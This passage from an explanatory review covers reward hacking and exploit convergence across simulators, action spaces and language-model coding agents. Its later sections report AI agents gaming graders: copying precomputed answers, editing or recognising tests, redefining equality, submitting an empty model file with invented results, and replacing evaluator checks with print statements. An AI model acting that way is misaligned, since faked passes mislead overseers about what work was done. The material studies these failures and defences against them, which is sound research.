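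Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hack. Deng and colleagues, who used a very similar environment, label an answer a hack if it contains a rigged test function, even when the solution is correct. *Steering RL Training* counts such an answer as correct but notes that the model attempted a hack. By the paper's own rule, its models hacked in about 79% of answers after training. Another 14% of answers had a correct solution that came with its own test function, so Deng and colleagues' rule could raise the figure to as much as 93%.

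The moment at which one labels a run can matter too. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, two runs faced the same judge with the same two degenerate answers planted in the starting model. In both, the first exploit to take hold was a claim that the model had used advanced algorithms and the answer was correct. In one run it lasted to the end. In the other, a promise to prove the answer by citing theorems emerged 20 steps later and had replaced it by step 300. The runs match if the label is the first exploit, but not if it is the last. (Each run started from its own fine-tuned copy of the model, so the seed for the main training stage may not be the only cause of the difference.)

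Lyu and colleagues also tested how much their threshold mattered. They counted an exploit once its share of answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. They found 9 exploits by that rule in the 24 runs they checked, and 12 by a looser rule that required a rise of 2.5 points in a single evaluation.

A run can be labelled "no exploit" only because the agent learned very little. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small grid world where an agent should put a ball in a box, but can block a camera and score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to this exploit 91.5% of the time. Heath also tried MONA, a method that restricts how far ahead the agent plans and rewards it with an overseer's approval. In the best run with a learned overseer, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with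 99.9% when the overseer's approval was exact. Heath attributes this to too little training. Runs like this need a different label from runs where the agent learned the task.

A researcher can limit these problems by fixing the labels before looking at the results, using the same labels to compare runs within and between algorithms, and reporting match rates at more than one level of detail.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

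Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two people label the same set of items. Let Pₒ be the share of items on which they agree. Let Pₑ be the share on which they would agree if each used the same mix of labels as before but assigned them independently of the other. Then:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is ordinarily used here to check that people can apply the labels consistently. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled 30 answers and agreed on every one, so κ = 1.

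One can also use kappa to compare two algorithms across many tasks, treating each task as an item. Suppose 100 programming tasks all allow two exploits, overwriting the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs, and each algorithm overwrites the tests in 80 tasks and hard-codes outputs in 20. By chance alone they would agree in 68 tasks (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If they actually agree in 76, κ is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25, and most of the agreement arises because both usually overwrite the tests. If they agree in 94, κ is about 0.81. Something about the individual tasks must then be influencing both algorithms, but kappa can't show whether it is the reward or another shared part of the setup.

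Kappa is no use for comparing repeated runs on a single task. Independent runs of A and B match at the rate Σ p_A(e) · p_B(e), which is also the formula for Pₑ, the agreement expected by chance. Kappa would therefore be about zero even if both algorithms nearly always found the same exploit. For a single task, the better baseline is how often runs of the same algorithm match each other.

Correcting for chance can also remove agreement that matters. If both algorithms overwrite the tests in 98 of the 100 tasks and agree in 96, κ is slightly below zero. But the researcher may want to explain why both usually overwrite the tests, and the reward may be the cause. Researchers should therefore report κ alongside the raw match rate.

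### Tasks that offer only one exploit

If a task has only one exploit, any two runs that find an exploit must find the same one. The match rate between A and B is then the probability that A hacks multiplied by the probability that B does, so it measures only how often the algorithms hack. Runs that hack would agree under either explanation, so their agreement is not evidence for either.

Researchers often deliberately build tasks with a single known exploit, because it is easy to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which five language models played the word game Wordle, and the only available hack was to find and read a hidden file containing the solution. Two of the models hacked in every attempt at the easiest of six hiding levels and in none at the harder levels. Their agreement at the easiest level doesn't show that they prefer the same exploit, because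 only one was available. Their similar drop at the next level is more interesting, because they could have differed there. The run_tests() environment also can't reveal a shared preference among exploits if all the fake test functions count as one exploit.

A task may also appear to offer many exploits when only one of them works often. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 types of degenerate answer on several judges. One of the judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of problems, while the next most successful answer, "Thought process:", worked on only 3.2%. If two optimisers each exploited this judge with one of the 14 answers, both would almost certainly use the brace.

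A researcher can show that matching runs could have found different exploits by blocking the exploit they found and training again. Lyu and colleagues did this in four runs, each with a rule that rejected one type of degenerate answer, and another exploit took hold every time. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the exploit that had come first in the original run, which delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other. The original runs could therefore easily have found other exploits, which makes a match between them more informative.

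## Could a shared simulator explain the agreement?

Two algorithms that train in the same simulator can both exploit its errors, however differently they search.

### How a simulator gives away reward

A physics simulator can't follow motion continuously. It calculates the forces, moves every object forward by a short time step, and repeats. The simplest rule, Euler's method, treats speed and force as constant during the step. For a weight on a spring, with position x, speed v, oscillation rate ω and time step h, the rule is:

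x′ = x + h · v

v′ = v − h · ω² · x

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x² and should stay constant. Substituting x′ and v′ into that expression shows that Euler's method multiplies it by 1 + h²ω² at every step. With ω = 10 per second and h = 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 1% per step, or 2.7-fold in one second. If the weight oscillates twice as fast, this numerical error increases its energy 50-fold in the same time.

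Karl Sims ran into this problem in the 1990s when he evolved virtual creatures to swim. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that some creatures quickly twitched small body parts and used the simulator's accumulated errors to speed through the water.

Contact between objects is another source of free energy. Objects can move into each other during a step, and the simulator must then push them apart. If it removes a 2-centimetre overlap within a 4-millisecond step, the objects separate at 5 metres per second, even if they were barely moving. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer steps for creatures with fewer cells. The search produced creatures with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed those cells out, and the creatures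 vibrated across the floor.

A force calculation can also be wrong. In 1997 Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that brakes an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a cable, and a solution scored well if it put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, which was scored as no stress. Rewarding low stress was reasonable, but the simulator calculated the stress incorrectly.

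All of these examples come from evolutionary search, but reinforcement learning agents find such flaws too. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders in the hide-and-seek game learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the seekers couldn't use it.

A simulator can also make a task too easy by being perfectly repeatable. In the original Atari research platform, nearly every game started in the same state and responded identically to the same actions, so an algorithm could memorise a sequence of button presses and ignore the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm designed to do this. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

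The remedy was "sticky actions", where the platform sometimes ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. With a 25% chance of this at each step, the Brute's average score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308. The score of DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method that responds to the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Random starting positions are a weaker remedy, because everything after the start is still repeatable. The paper also mentions that an agent can trigger bugs in Q*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, but it doesn't say whether these include the bug that the canonical evolution strategy found.

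### Why optimisers find the errors

An optimiser can exploit simulator errors without searching for them. Suppose two policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator scores each one point too high or one point too low, independently and with equal probability. The higher of the two scores is too high three times in four, so on average it overstates the policy's real performance by half a point. With ten such policies, the highest score is almost a full point too high on average.

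Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, called this the simulation optimisation bias. They assumed that physical parameters such as mass and friction are uncertain, and that training averages the return over n sampled settings of them. If Ĵₙ(θ) is that average for a policy with parameters θ, and J(θ) is the policy's expected return over all possible settings, the bias is:

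bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

Both maxima are over all values of θ. The bias can't be negative, because choosing the best policy for each sample is at least as good, on average, as choosing one policy for all of them. The formula doesn't include an algorithm, so Muratore and colleagues expected any optimisation method to exploit a simulator's imperfections, which is the modest claim about convergence. Two thorough optimisers that use the same sampled settings will also tend to overrate the same policies, which could make them choose the same exploit.

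### Reward hacking and model exploitation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal way to separate a simulator's flaws from those of a reward. Keep the reward function fixed, and let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π under transition model T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

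If T is the real system and T′ is the simulator, policy π is better in reality but policy π′ scores higher in the simulator. The paper calls this reversal "model exploitation". Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking as the same reversal between two reward functions, with the transition model fixed. In the boat game, if the targets stay down after the boat hits them, the ranking of circling and finishing reverses even though the reward is unchanged, so the two versions of the game are exploitable.

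The paper proves that one can rewrite every case of model exploitation as a case of reward hacking. Take the two policies above, and let F_T(π) be the discounted visit counts of π in the real system. Then define a new reward function:

R′ = F_T(π′) − F_T(π)

R′ rewards each action in each state according to how much more often π′ takes it than π does. In the real system, π′ earns more of this reward than π, by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, but the original reward R still ranks π higher. R and R′ therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders, which is reward hacking.

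So if we know only that an optimiser favoured π′ over π, we can't tell whether it had a sound reward in a faulty simulator or a faulty reward in an accurate one. And because any exploit can be described as a reward flaw, such a description is no evidence for the reward explanation.

However, the proof does not show that the original reward was at fault. In the proof, R is the correct reward, and R′ is an artificial one that nobody could write down without already knowing both policies. R′ is only guaranteed to reverse the ranking of this one pair, and a third policy may score higher on it than either. In practice, the researcher knows which reward the optimiser used and can change the simulator to see what happens.

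The reverse rewriting is not always possible. Suppose one reward function gives a point whenever the agent presses button A, and another gives a point for button B. A policy that always presses A and a policy that always presses B each score 1/(1 − γ) under one reward and zero under the other, whatever the buttons do. No change to the simulator can therefore affect which policy scores higher under either reward, so some exploits come from the reward alone. The lone opening brace that fooled a judge also did not come from a simulator error, because the transition model only appends text.

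Another theorem in the paper implies that almost any imperfect simulator is exploitable to some degree. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy, two transition models that rank policies differently will put at least one pair in opposite orders, unless one of the models scores every policy the same. We therefore learn little about a particular exploit from knowing that the simulator has a flaw, and the size of the flaw matters more.

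The paper also limits how large the reversal can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective length of an episode, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for what happens next. The two models' values for any policy then differ by at most:

H − H / (1 + (H − 1)δ)

With δ = 0.001, the limit is about 0.09 points out of a possible 10 when H = 10, but 9 points out of a possible 100 when H = 100, so small errors can be worth much more in long episodes. The limit is of little use for an ordinary deterministic physics engine, though, because two predicted states that differ even slightly count as entirely different, which makes δ equal to 1.

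### Two audits from 2026

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a simulator can make quite different controllers agree, although it audited failures rather than learned exploits. In one benchmark task, a robot places a can in a basket. During one episode, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single 4-millisecond step, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

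The researchers traced such ejections to PhysX, a widely used physics engine. The version in this benchmark calculates distances badly for very small shapes, such as those that make up a thin basket wall. The engine therefore reports an overlap of about 2 centimetres between objects that aren't touching, and removes it in one step.

To test this diagnosis, they recorded the robot's commands and replayed each episode, first exactly and then with one parameter changed from a tenth of a second before the ejection. When they capped the speed at which the engine separates objects at 1 metre per second, 18 of one neural policy's 21 failures with an ejection became successes. The benchmark's own scripted demonstration failed 22 times, 16 of them with an ejection, and 13 of those 16 became successes with the cap. The script follows fixed instructions and maximises no reward, so a shared reward can't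 explain why it and the neural policy failed in the same way.

Making the can ten times heavier also rescued 14 of the 21 episodes, and giving the engine more iterations to resolve contacts rescued 12, although the can still flew off much faster than it did with the cap. Almost any disturbance can change the outcome of a delicate contact. An exploit that disappears after one change to a simulator may therefore have been sensitive to changes in general, and a researcher needs to test other changes for comparison to find out.

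Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a simulator that is a neural network. It predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and a policy trains on "imagined" episodes made of these predictions. Singh rebuilt the simulator from a published system, trained policies inside it, and tested them in a separate model of the robot in the physics engine MuJoCo.

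Policies from three rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 physics episodes, although at most 0.2% of 512 episodes had ended in a fall in imagination. A policy trained in the original authors' released simulator fell in only 10% of its physics episodes, but its imagined return was lower (2.07, against 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 for the other three). The original authors' own policy fell in just 1 of 80 episodes, so it was possible to walk in the physics model.

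Singh found a likely cause in the training data, which contained 10,000 recorded moments of walking and no falls, so the simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original policy. Singh used one robot and a hand-built physics model and did not test on hardware, so the exact fall rates may not carry over.

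All of Singh's policies came from the same reinforcement learning code, but evolution strategies can exploit learned simulators too. Dharna and colleagues describe how Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES to train a small controller inside a learned version of the video game Doom. The controller moved in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which is impossible in the real game. The two cases support the modest claim, but they involve different simulators and different exploits, so they are not an example of exploit convergence.

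### Testing whether an exploit depends on the simulator

To test for model exploitation, a researcher can run both the exploit and the intended behaviour in the original simulator and in a replacement, with the same reward function, and compare the four returns. If the exploit has a higher return than the intended behaviour in the original simulator but a lower one in the replacement, the simulator was at least part of the cause.

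An exploit that fails when run in a second physics engine may simply be fragile, because ordinary skills often fail there too. Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, trained three simulated robots to hop, run or walk in an engine called DART and tested them in MuJoCo. The policies kept only 14% to 39% of their return, though the researchers also added a delay to the controls and varied physical properties, so the engine wasn't the only cause. It therefore helps to also retrain in the second engine, which tests whether the reward still leads optimisers to the exploit when they can adapt to the new physics.

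If the exploit survives the change of engine, the support this gives the reward explanation depends on what the engines share. In a stress test without a robot, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 positions. PhysX threw it out in 91% of them and MuJoCo in 5%. When they shortened the time over which MuJoCo resolves contacts from 20 to 8 milliseconds, MuJoCo threw it out in 42%. A third engine, Bullet, pushed the can out of a 2-centimetre overlap at about 1 metre per second by default and about 10 metres per second with a different setting. All three engines let objects overlap and then push them apart, so an exploit that relies on this push could survive a move between them. A method such as Rigid IPC would be a better replacement because, as Zhou and colleagues note, it guarantees that no step ends with objects overlapping.

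*PolySim* (2025) trains a humanoid robot's policy in several engines at once, so that it relies less on the quirks of any one. This too leaves in place any approximation that all the engines share. Learned simulators can have the same problem if they learn from the same data. All three of Singh's rebuilt simulators almost never predicted a fall, so moving a policy from one to another would probably not have exposed the flaw.

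Halving the time step is a more specific test. For the spring above, halving h cuts the one-second energy growth from 2.7-fold to 1.65-fold, and halving h again cuts the growth to 1.28-fold. An exploit that depends on this kind of error should earn less as the step shrinks, while one that depends only on the reward should keep its score. The policy must still issue commands at the same rate, or the test will also change the action space.

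An exploit that survives a shorter step may still come from the simulator, for example from a flaw in how it handles contact. An engine that removes a 2-centimetre overlap in one step must push the objects apart at 5 metres per second if the step lasts 4 milliseconds, but at 10 if it lasts 2, so halving the step could make the exploit stronger. A shorter step might not affect Feldt's overflow at all, because the overflow depended on the size of the force.

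Randomising friction, mass and similar parameters tests whether an exploit depends on particular values. Muratore and colleagues show that the bias they study tends to shrink as training covers more sampled settings. But their argument assumes that the real system is among the possible settings. If every setting uses the same faulty contact formula, averaging over them leaves the fault in place. Yu and colleagues randomised such parameters during training, and their policies still transferred badly.

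An exploit can disappear under randomisation without depending on a simulator flaw. It may need precise timing, which random disturbances would also spoil in the real world.

The clearest test is to repair the suspected flaw and leave everything else alone. When Zhou and colleagues corrected the distance calculation in PhysX, the number of scripted demonstration episodes with ejections or similar errors in the can task fell from 18 to 1. The neural policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes across five container tasks, compared with 89 before, and its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed (719 successes out of 780, compared with 721 before). This test requires knowing the flaw, which took them a long investigation to find. They didn't train anything in the repaired engine. To learn whether a simulator flaw caused two optimisers to find the same exploit, one would have to train with each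 optimiser before and after the repair.

Even a perfect replacement simulator would not remove every shared cause. The hide-and-seek seekers could probably still surf on boxes in a second simulator that accepted the same commands.

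## How does the choice of action space decide which exploits are reached?

The action space determines which behaviours a policy can produce, and it affects how easily an optimiser finds each one by chance. No optimiser can find an exploit that no combination of commands produces, however well it would score. Almost any optimiser will try an exploit early if a single command produces it.

If an exploit needs six particular moves in a row and the policy chooses among four moves, random play gets all six right once in 4⁶ = 4,096 tries. If a fifth command that performs the whole sequence is added, random play hits the exploit with its first command once in five tries, whichever optimiser learns from the result. The added command changes neither the reward function nor the situations the policy can reach.

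This can completely change how often optimisers agree. Give two optimisers 1,000 random tries each, and suppose that each adopts the exploit if it ever comes across it. With four moves, each finds it with probability 22%, so both find it only about 5% of the time. With the fifth command, both are practically certain to find it. If the fifth command does something irrelevant instead, the exploit becomes rarer, because random play now gets the six moves right only once in 5⁶ = 15,625 tries. (An evolution strategy varies parameters instead of actions, so its odds would differ from these.)

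Designers rarely add a command that performs an exploit outright, but ordinary choices about how to control a robot can have a similar effect.

### Torques and target angles

A policy can control a simulated robot by setting the turning force, or torque, at each joint. Alternatively, it can set a target angle and leave a simple controller to calculate the torque τ:

τ = k · (q̂ − q) − c · q̇

Here q̂ is the target angle, q the current angle, q̇ the joint's speed, and k and c are fixed constants for stiffness and damping. If a knee starts to sag, q moves away from q̂ and the controller pushes the knee back. A policy can therefore keep the robot standing by issuing the same target angles at every step. A constant torque doesn't respond to a sagging knee, so a policy that sets torques has to keep adjusting them.

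Many walking tasks give a survival bonus for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen, so standing still can be an exploit. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) compared the two action spaces on standard walking tasks, using the reinforcement learning method TD3 and ten seeds per experiment. With target angles, training was more likely to get stuck on standing still and collecting the bonus. The problem was worst for Walker2D, a two-legged robot.

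Changing the reward had the same effect. When Reda and colleagues raised Walker2D's survival bonus from 1 to 5, the agent learned to balance but never stepped forward. Two algorithms may therefore both produce agents that stand still because the bonus is too large or because standing takes only a constant command. They tested only TD3, but other optimisers would probably find a constant output easily too, since it is about the simplest thing a network can learn.

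Target angles don't always favour an exploit. In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2016) rewarded simulated animals for imitating a reference motion, and compared four action spaces: torques, target angles, target speeds and muscle activations. A running raptor scored 0.61 out of 1 with torques and 0.95 with target angles. A simpler two-legged figure scored almost the same with both (0.90 and 0.91). Target angles may have worked so well partly because standing still earns little when the reward is for matching a running animal. Reda and colleagues also point out that designers had tuned the standard walking tasks for torques.

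One of the torque policies may have found an exploit of its own. The policy made a simulated dog jitter unnaturally, yet the dog handled bumpy ground surprisingly well. An episode stopped earning reward if the dog's trunk touched the ground for too long, and Peng and van de Panne suspected that the jitter kept the contacts too short to count as a fall.

### How long each command lasts

Many simulators hold each command for several time steps before the policy can choose again. Suppose there are four commands, and an exploit requires a particular one to stay on for 12 steps. If the policy chooses at every step, random play does this once in 4¹² (about 17 million) tries. If each command lasts four steps, only three choices have to be right, and random play succeeds once in 64 tries. But an exploit that needs a different command at every step becomes impossible.

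How often a policy issues commands also affects ordinary learning. Reda and colleagues found that Walker2D did best with a new command at every step, a four-legged robot with one every two steps, and a humanoid with one every three or four. Peng and van de Panne trained separate policies at rates from 15 to 120 commands per second. The torque policies lost more of their performance at low rates than the target-angle policies did, because the target-angle policies have a low-level controller that keeps correcting the joints between commands. These experiments measured scores, not exploits, but using the same default command rate is another possible reason for two research teams to find the same exploit.

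### Commands at the limits

Practitioners had often noticed that trained policies mostly issue the largest or smallest command available, even when they could choose anything in between. Engineers call this bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) set out to explain it in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*

Their explanation starts from optimal control theory. Let the command a lie between −1 and 1, let the state s change at the rate f(s) + g(s) · a, and let the reward be r(s) − c(a), where c(a) is the cost of issuing the command. At each moment, the best command maximises:

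H = r(s) − c(a) + p · (f(s) + g(s) · a)

Here p measures how much a small change in the state would add to future reward. If the reward doesn't penalise commands, a appears only in the term p · g(s) · a. This term is linear in a, so its maximum is at one end of the range. If p · g(s) is 0.6, for example, the best command is 1, the upper limit. If the reward subtracts a², the policy has to maximise 0.6a − a², and the best command is 0.3. If it subtracts the absolute value of a instead, the best command is 0.

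The derivation doesn't depend on a particular algorithm, so it implies that any good optimiser will push commands to their limits when the reward doesn't penalise them. Seyde and colleagues tested this with four reinforcement learning algorithms of quite different designs (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2). They replaced the usual Gaussian policy, which can choose any value in the range, with one that could choose only the two extremes. On most tasks this made little difference to the score. They also found that ordinary Gaussian policies trained with MPO consistently chose extreme commands on several tasks.

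Seyde and colleagues tested whether the two-valued policies did well only because extreme commands explore more widely. They trained two new policies, one two-valued and one Gaussian, to copy a finished Gaussian policy, so neither had to discover a solution. The two-valued copy did about as well as the Gaussian copy on every task except humanoid walking. The original Gaussian policies must therefore have relied mainly on extreme commands.

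The main cause is thus the reward and the limits together, not the form of the policy. The reward doesn't penalise large commands, and the limits determine how large they can be. If a designer doubled the limits in the equation above, the best command without a penalty would double too. When Seyde and colleagues added a penalty for large or abrupt commands, the policies issued smaller and smoother ones, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the effective objective can make different algorithms agree. The agreement depends on more than the reward function, however, because the derivation also assumes that the state's rate of change is linear in the command. The behaviour is harmless in a simulator but can wear out a real robot, so whether it counts as an exploit depends on what the designer intended.

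Restricting the commands can also remove an exploit. Another experiment compared three policies with the same reward function, in which rewards were rare and large commands carried a penalty. A Gaussian policy and a policy that could choose −1, 0 or 1 could both avoid the penalty by doing nothing. They ended up reducing the penalty and never solved the tasks. A policy that could choose only −1 or 1 had to keep moving, so it found the rewards and solved the tasks.

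### Action resolution and abrupt changes in behaviour

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of how reward hacking depends on what a policy can do. It introduces nine flawed proxy rewards across four environments. In the traffic environment, the policy drove some of the cars on a simulated highway, and the real goal was short commutes with little acceleration. In the COVID environment, it tightened or relaxed social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. In the fourth environment, the Atari game Riverraid, it flew a plane over a river.

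Each policy was trained on the proxy reward and then measured on the true reward, which represents what the designer wanted. The main experiment varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
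| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
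| Glucose | Counts health risk, not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The third row shows the clearest abrupt change. Small networks learned to merge a car from a ramp, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. To see why stopping the car scores well, suppose that nine highway cars travel at 25 metres per second if nobody merges, and that merging slows all ten cars to 20. The average speed is 20 if the car merges and 22.5 if it never moves. The exploit earns a higher proxy reward at every network size, but the small networks did not reach it.

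In the COVID environment, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed much strain, which kept illness and average restrictions low but would have been politically damaging. In the glucose environment, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and calculated that this treatment cost more overall. In Riverraid, larger networks flew better and also earned more true reward. However, some agents found a simulator bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so they survived without shooting.

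Pan and colleagues varied the resolution of the action space by rounding the acceleration that the traffic policy chose to the nearest multiple of a number ε. If ε is 0.5, a command of 0.7 becomes 0.5, while if ε is 0.1 it stays at 0.7. They kept the network size fixed. As the commands became finer, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant, so a higher proxy reward can't explain why finer control led to worse outcomes. The experiment measured only rewards, so it doesn't show whether the policies used different exploits at different resolutions.

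Better observations had a similar but weaker effect. When more random testing in the COVID environment gave the policy better information about infections, the true reward fell slightly and the proxy reward changed little. Longer training could also reduce the true reward. With the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward rose at first and then declined, although larger networks had not reduced it.

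The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where hacking occurred, so a designer may not notice a flawed proxy by looking for conflicts between the two in ordinary episodes. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compare a policy's choices with those of a trusted policy. On at least one task, each detector had less than a 60% chance of rating a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%.

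The study can't show whether different algorithms find the same exploit, because it used only one algorithm in each environment (PPO for traffic and COVID, SAC for glucose, and IMPALA for Riverraid). It does show that one algorithm trained on one proxy reward can learn quite different behaviours, depending on the size of the policy network and how precisely the agent can set its actions.

### The fusion reactor's coils

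Removing commands from the action space can be a practical way to fix an exploit. Dharna and colleagues recount how researchers used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a reactor that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field. The first successful network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the tokamak that the physicists who ran it asked the team not to use the strategy again, for fear of breaking the reactor. The team removed those coils from the action space and retrained the network, which then controlled the plasma without the strain.

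The team could instead have added a penalty for strain to the reward. The network could then have used the coils gently, but someone would have had to measure the strain and choose the size of the penalty. Removing the coils required neither step and would have worked against any optimiser, but it would have been a poor fix if the network had needed those coils for its task.

### When actions include editing files and running code

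A language model that only writes an answer can exploit a grader only through the text of that answer. If it can also run programs and edit files, it may be able to tamper with the grader itself. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, lets an agent view, edit and run every file in its folder, including the tests. The agent can therefore write a program that looks up the expected answers, or alter the tests so that they always pass. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers deliberately gave a model write access to its evaluator, and it learned to replace the real checks with harmless print statements. They acknowledge that restricting such permissions is generally simpler than their remedy, which intervenes on the model's internal representations.

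In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how restrictions affect exploits by running thirteen language models on multi-step tasks in an ordinary environment and a hardened one. The hardened environment restricted file access, protected the grader and added checks on intermediate steps. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Restricting file access alone cut exploits by 36.9%.

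In one of these tasks, an agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. The honest method takes about eight tool calls. An agent running OpenAI's o3 used two calls to list the files in its folder, find one that held the grader's precomputed answers, and copy them. When Thaman made that file inaccessible, the same agent solved the task honestly. The original action space had made the exploit possible and much shorter than the honest method.

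Permission to read the program that checks submissions can be enough for an agent to find an exploit. In another task, an agent running DeepSeek-R1-Zero read this program and worked out that the program never opened the trained model it asked for. The agent then submitted an empty model file with invented results, which protecting the program from edits would not have prevented.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) varied models' access to tests that had been altered to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Making the tests read-only made editing them useless, which reduced cheating especially in Claude Opus 4.1, since it had mainly cheated that way. But models could still write code that recognised a particular test, or redefine when two values count as equal. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also made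 the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

Models with the same tools also cheated in different ways. On one set of tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods at least 14% of the time. A shared action space is therefore not enough to lead models to the same exploit. When different models did all edit the tests, they relied on a permission that the researchers could remove.

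More convenient tools can increase cheating without making new exploits possible. For the harder software tasks, Zhong and colleagues compared a simple setup, where the model could only run shell commands, with one that added Python, a text editor and a tool for thinking. Shell commands are enough to edit any file, so the simple setup already allowed the same exploits. Models still cheated more with the extra tools, but the mix of cheating methods didn't differ significantly. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because developers had mostly trained the models with such tools.

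Some searches evolve programs. In FunSearch, a language model repeatedly rewrites a short program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version. Alex Novikov, one of its researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that asking a model for code to be executed seems particularly prone to reward hacking, probably more so than evolving restricted kinds of object. Unlike a list of numbers, a program can act on the system that scores it. Novikov's team saw programs alter their own inputs, return complex numbers to a scorer designed for real ones, and even find and change the correct answer in the computer's memory. Novikov's comparison is an impression rather than the result of a controlled test, but the examples show how much executable code adds to what a search can express.

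Restricting what a search can express can sometimes help it find better solutions. When researchers noticed a symmetry in some of FunSearch's best solutions to a mathematical problem, they restricted it to solutions with that symmetry, and it quickly found much better ones.

### Does a new action space change the task?

If an exploit disappears when a researcher removes a command, that shows only that the exploit needed the command. For example, if an engineer locked the wrist of the arm that turned its Lego block upside down, no optimiser could flip the block, but the reward would still be wrong. The reward explanation and the shared-setup explanation both predict that the exploit will disappear, so its disappearance doesn't favour either one. But if the optimisers then find another way to raise the block's bottom face without stacking, such as tipping the block onto its side, the reward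 is probably at fault.

A better test changes how easy the exploit is to find while keeping it possible. In the six-move example, a researcher can train both optimisers with and without the shortcut. If they find the same exploit only when the shortcut is available, the action space explains much of the agreement.

The main objection to such tests is that a new action space also changes the task. The transition model T and the reward function R both take the action as an input, so new commands can change both. Even the six-move shortcut can change the task, through discounting. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives after six steps is multiplied by 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, but if the shortcut counts as a single step, the same reward is multiplied by 0.9. To avoid this, the researcher has to discount by time in the simulator and not by the number of commands. Reda and colleagues faced a similar problem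 when they switched from torques to target angles, because their low-level controller calculated five torques for every command. They kept the comparison fair by adding up the energy penalty over all five.

Changing a language-model agent's action space changes even more things at once. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares a set of predefined tools with shell commands alone. Its authors caution that the result reflects the whole interface, including the tools' instructions and built-in checks, and not just the number of tools.

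A researcher can partly answer the objection by reproducing the old exploit in the new action space and scoring it there. If this is impossible, the new action space cannot express the exploit. If the exploit is possible but now scores below the intended behaviour, the effective objective has changed. If it still scores higher but the optimisers no longer find it, the new commands have made it harder to reach. For the robot that stood still, the researcher could train a torque policy to copy the standing posture and check whether it receives the same bonus.

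## Can starting states or network architecture steer every algorithm the same way?

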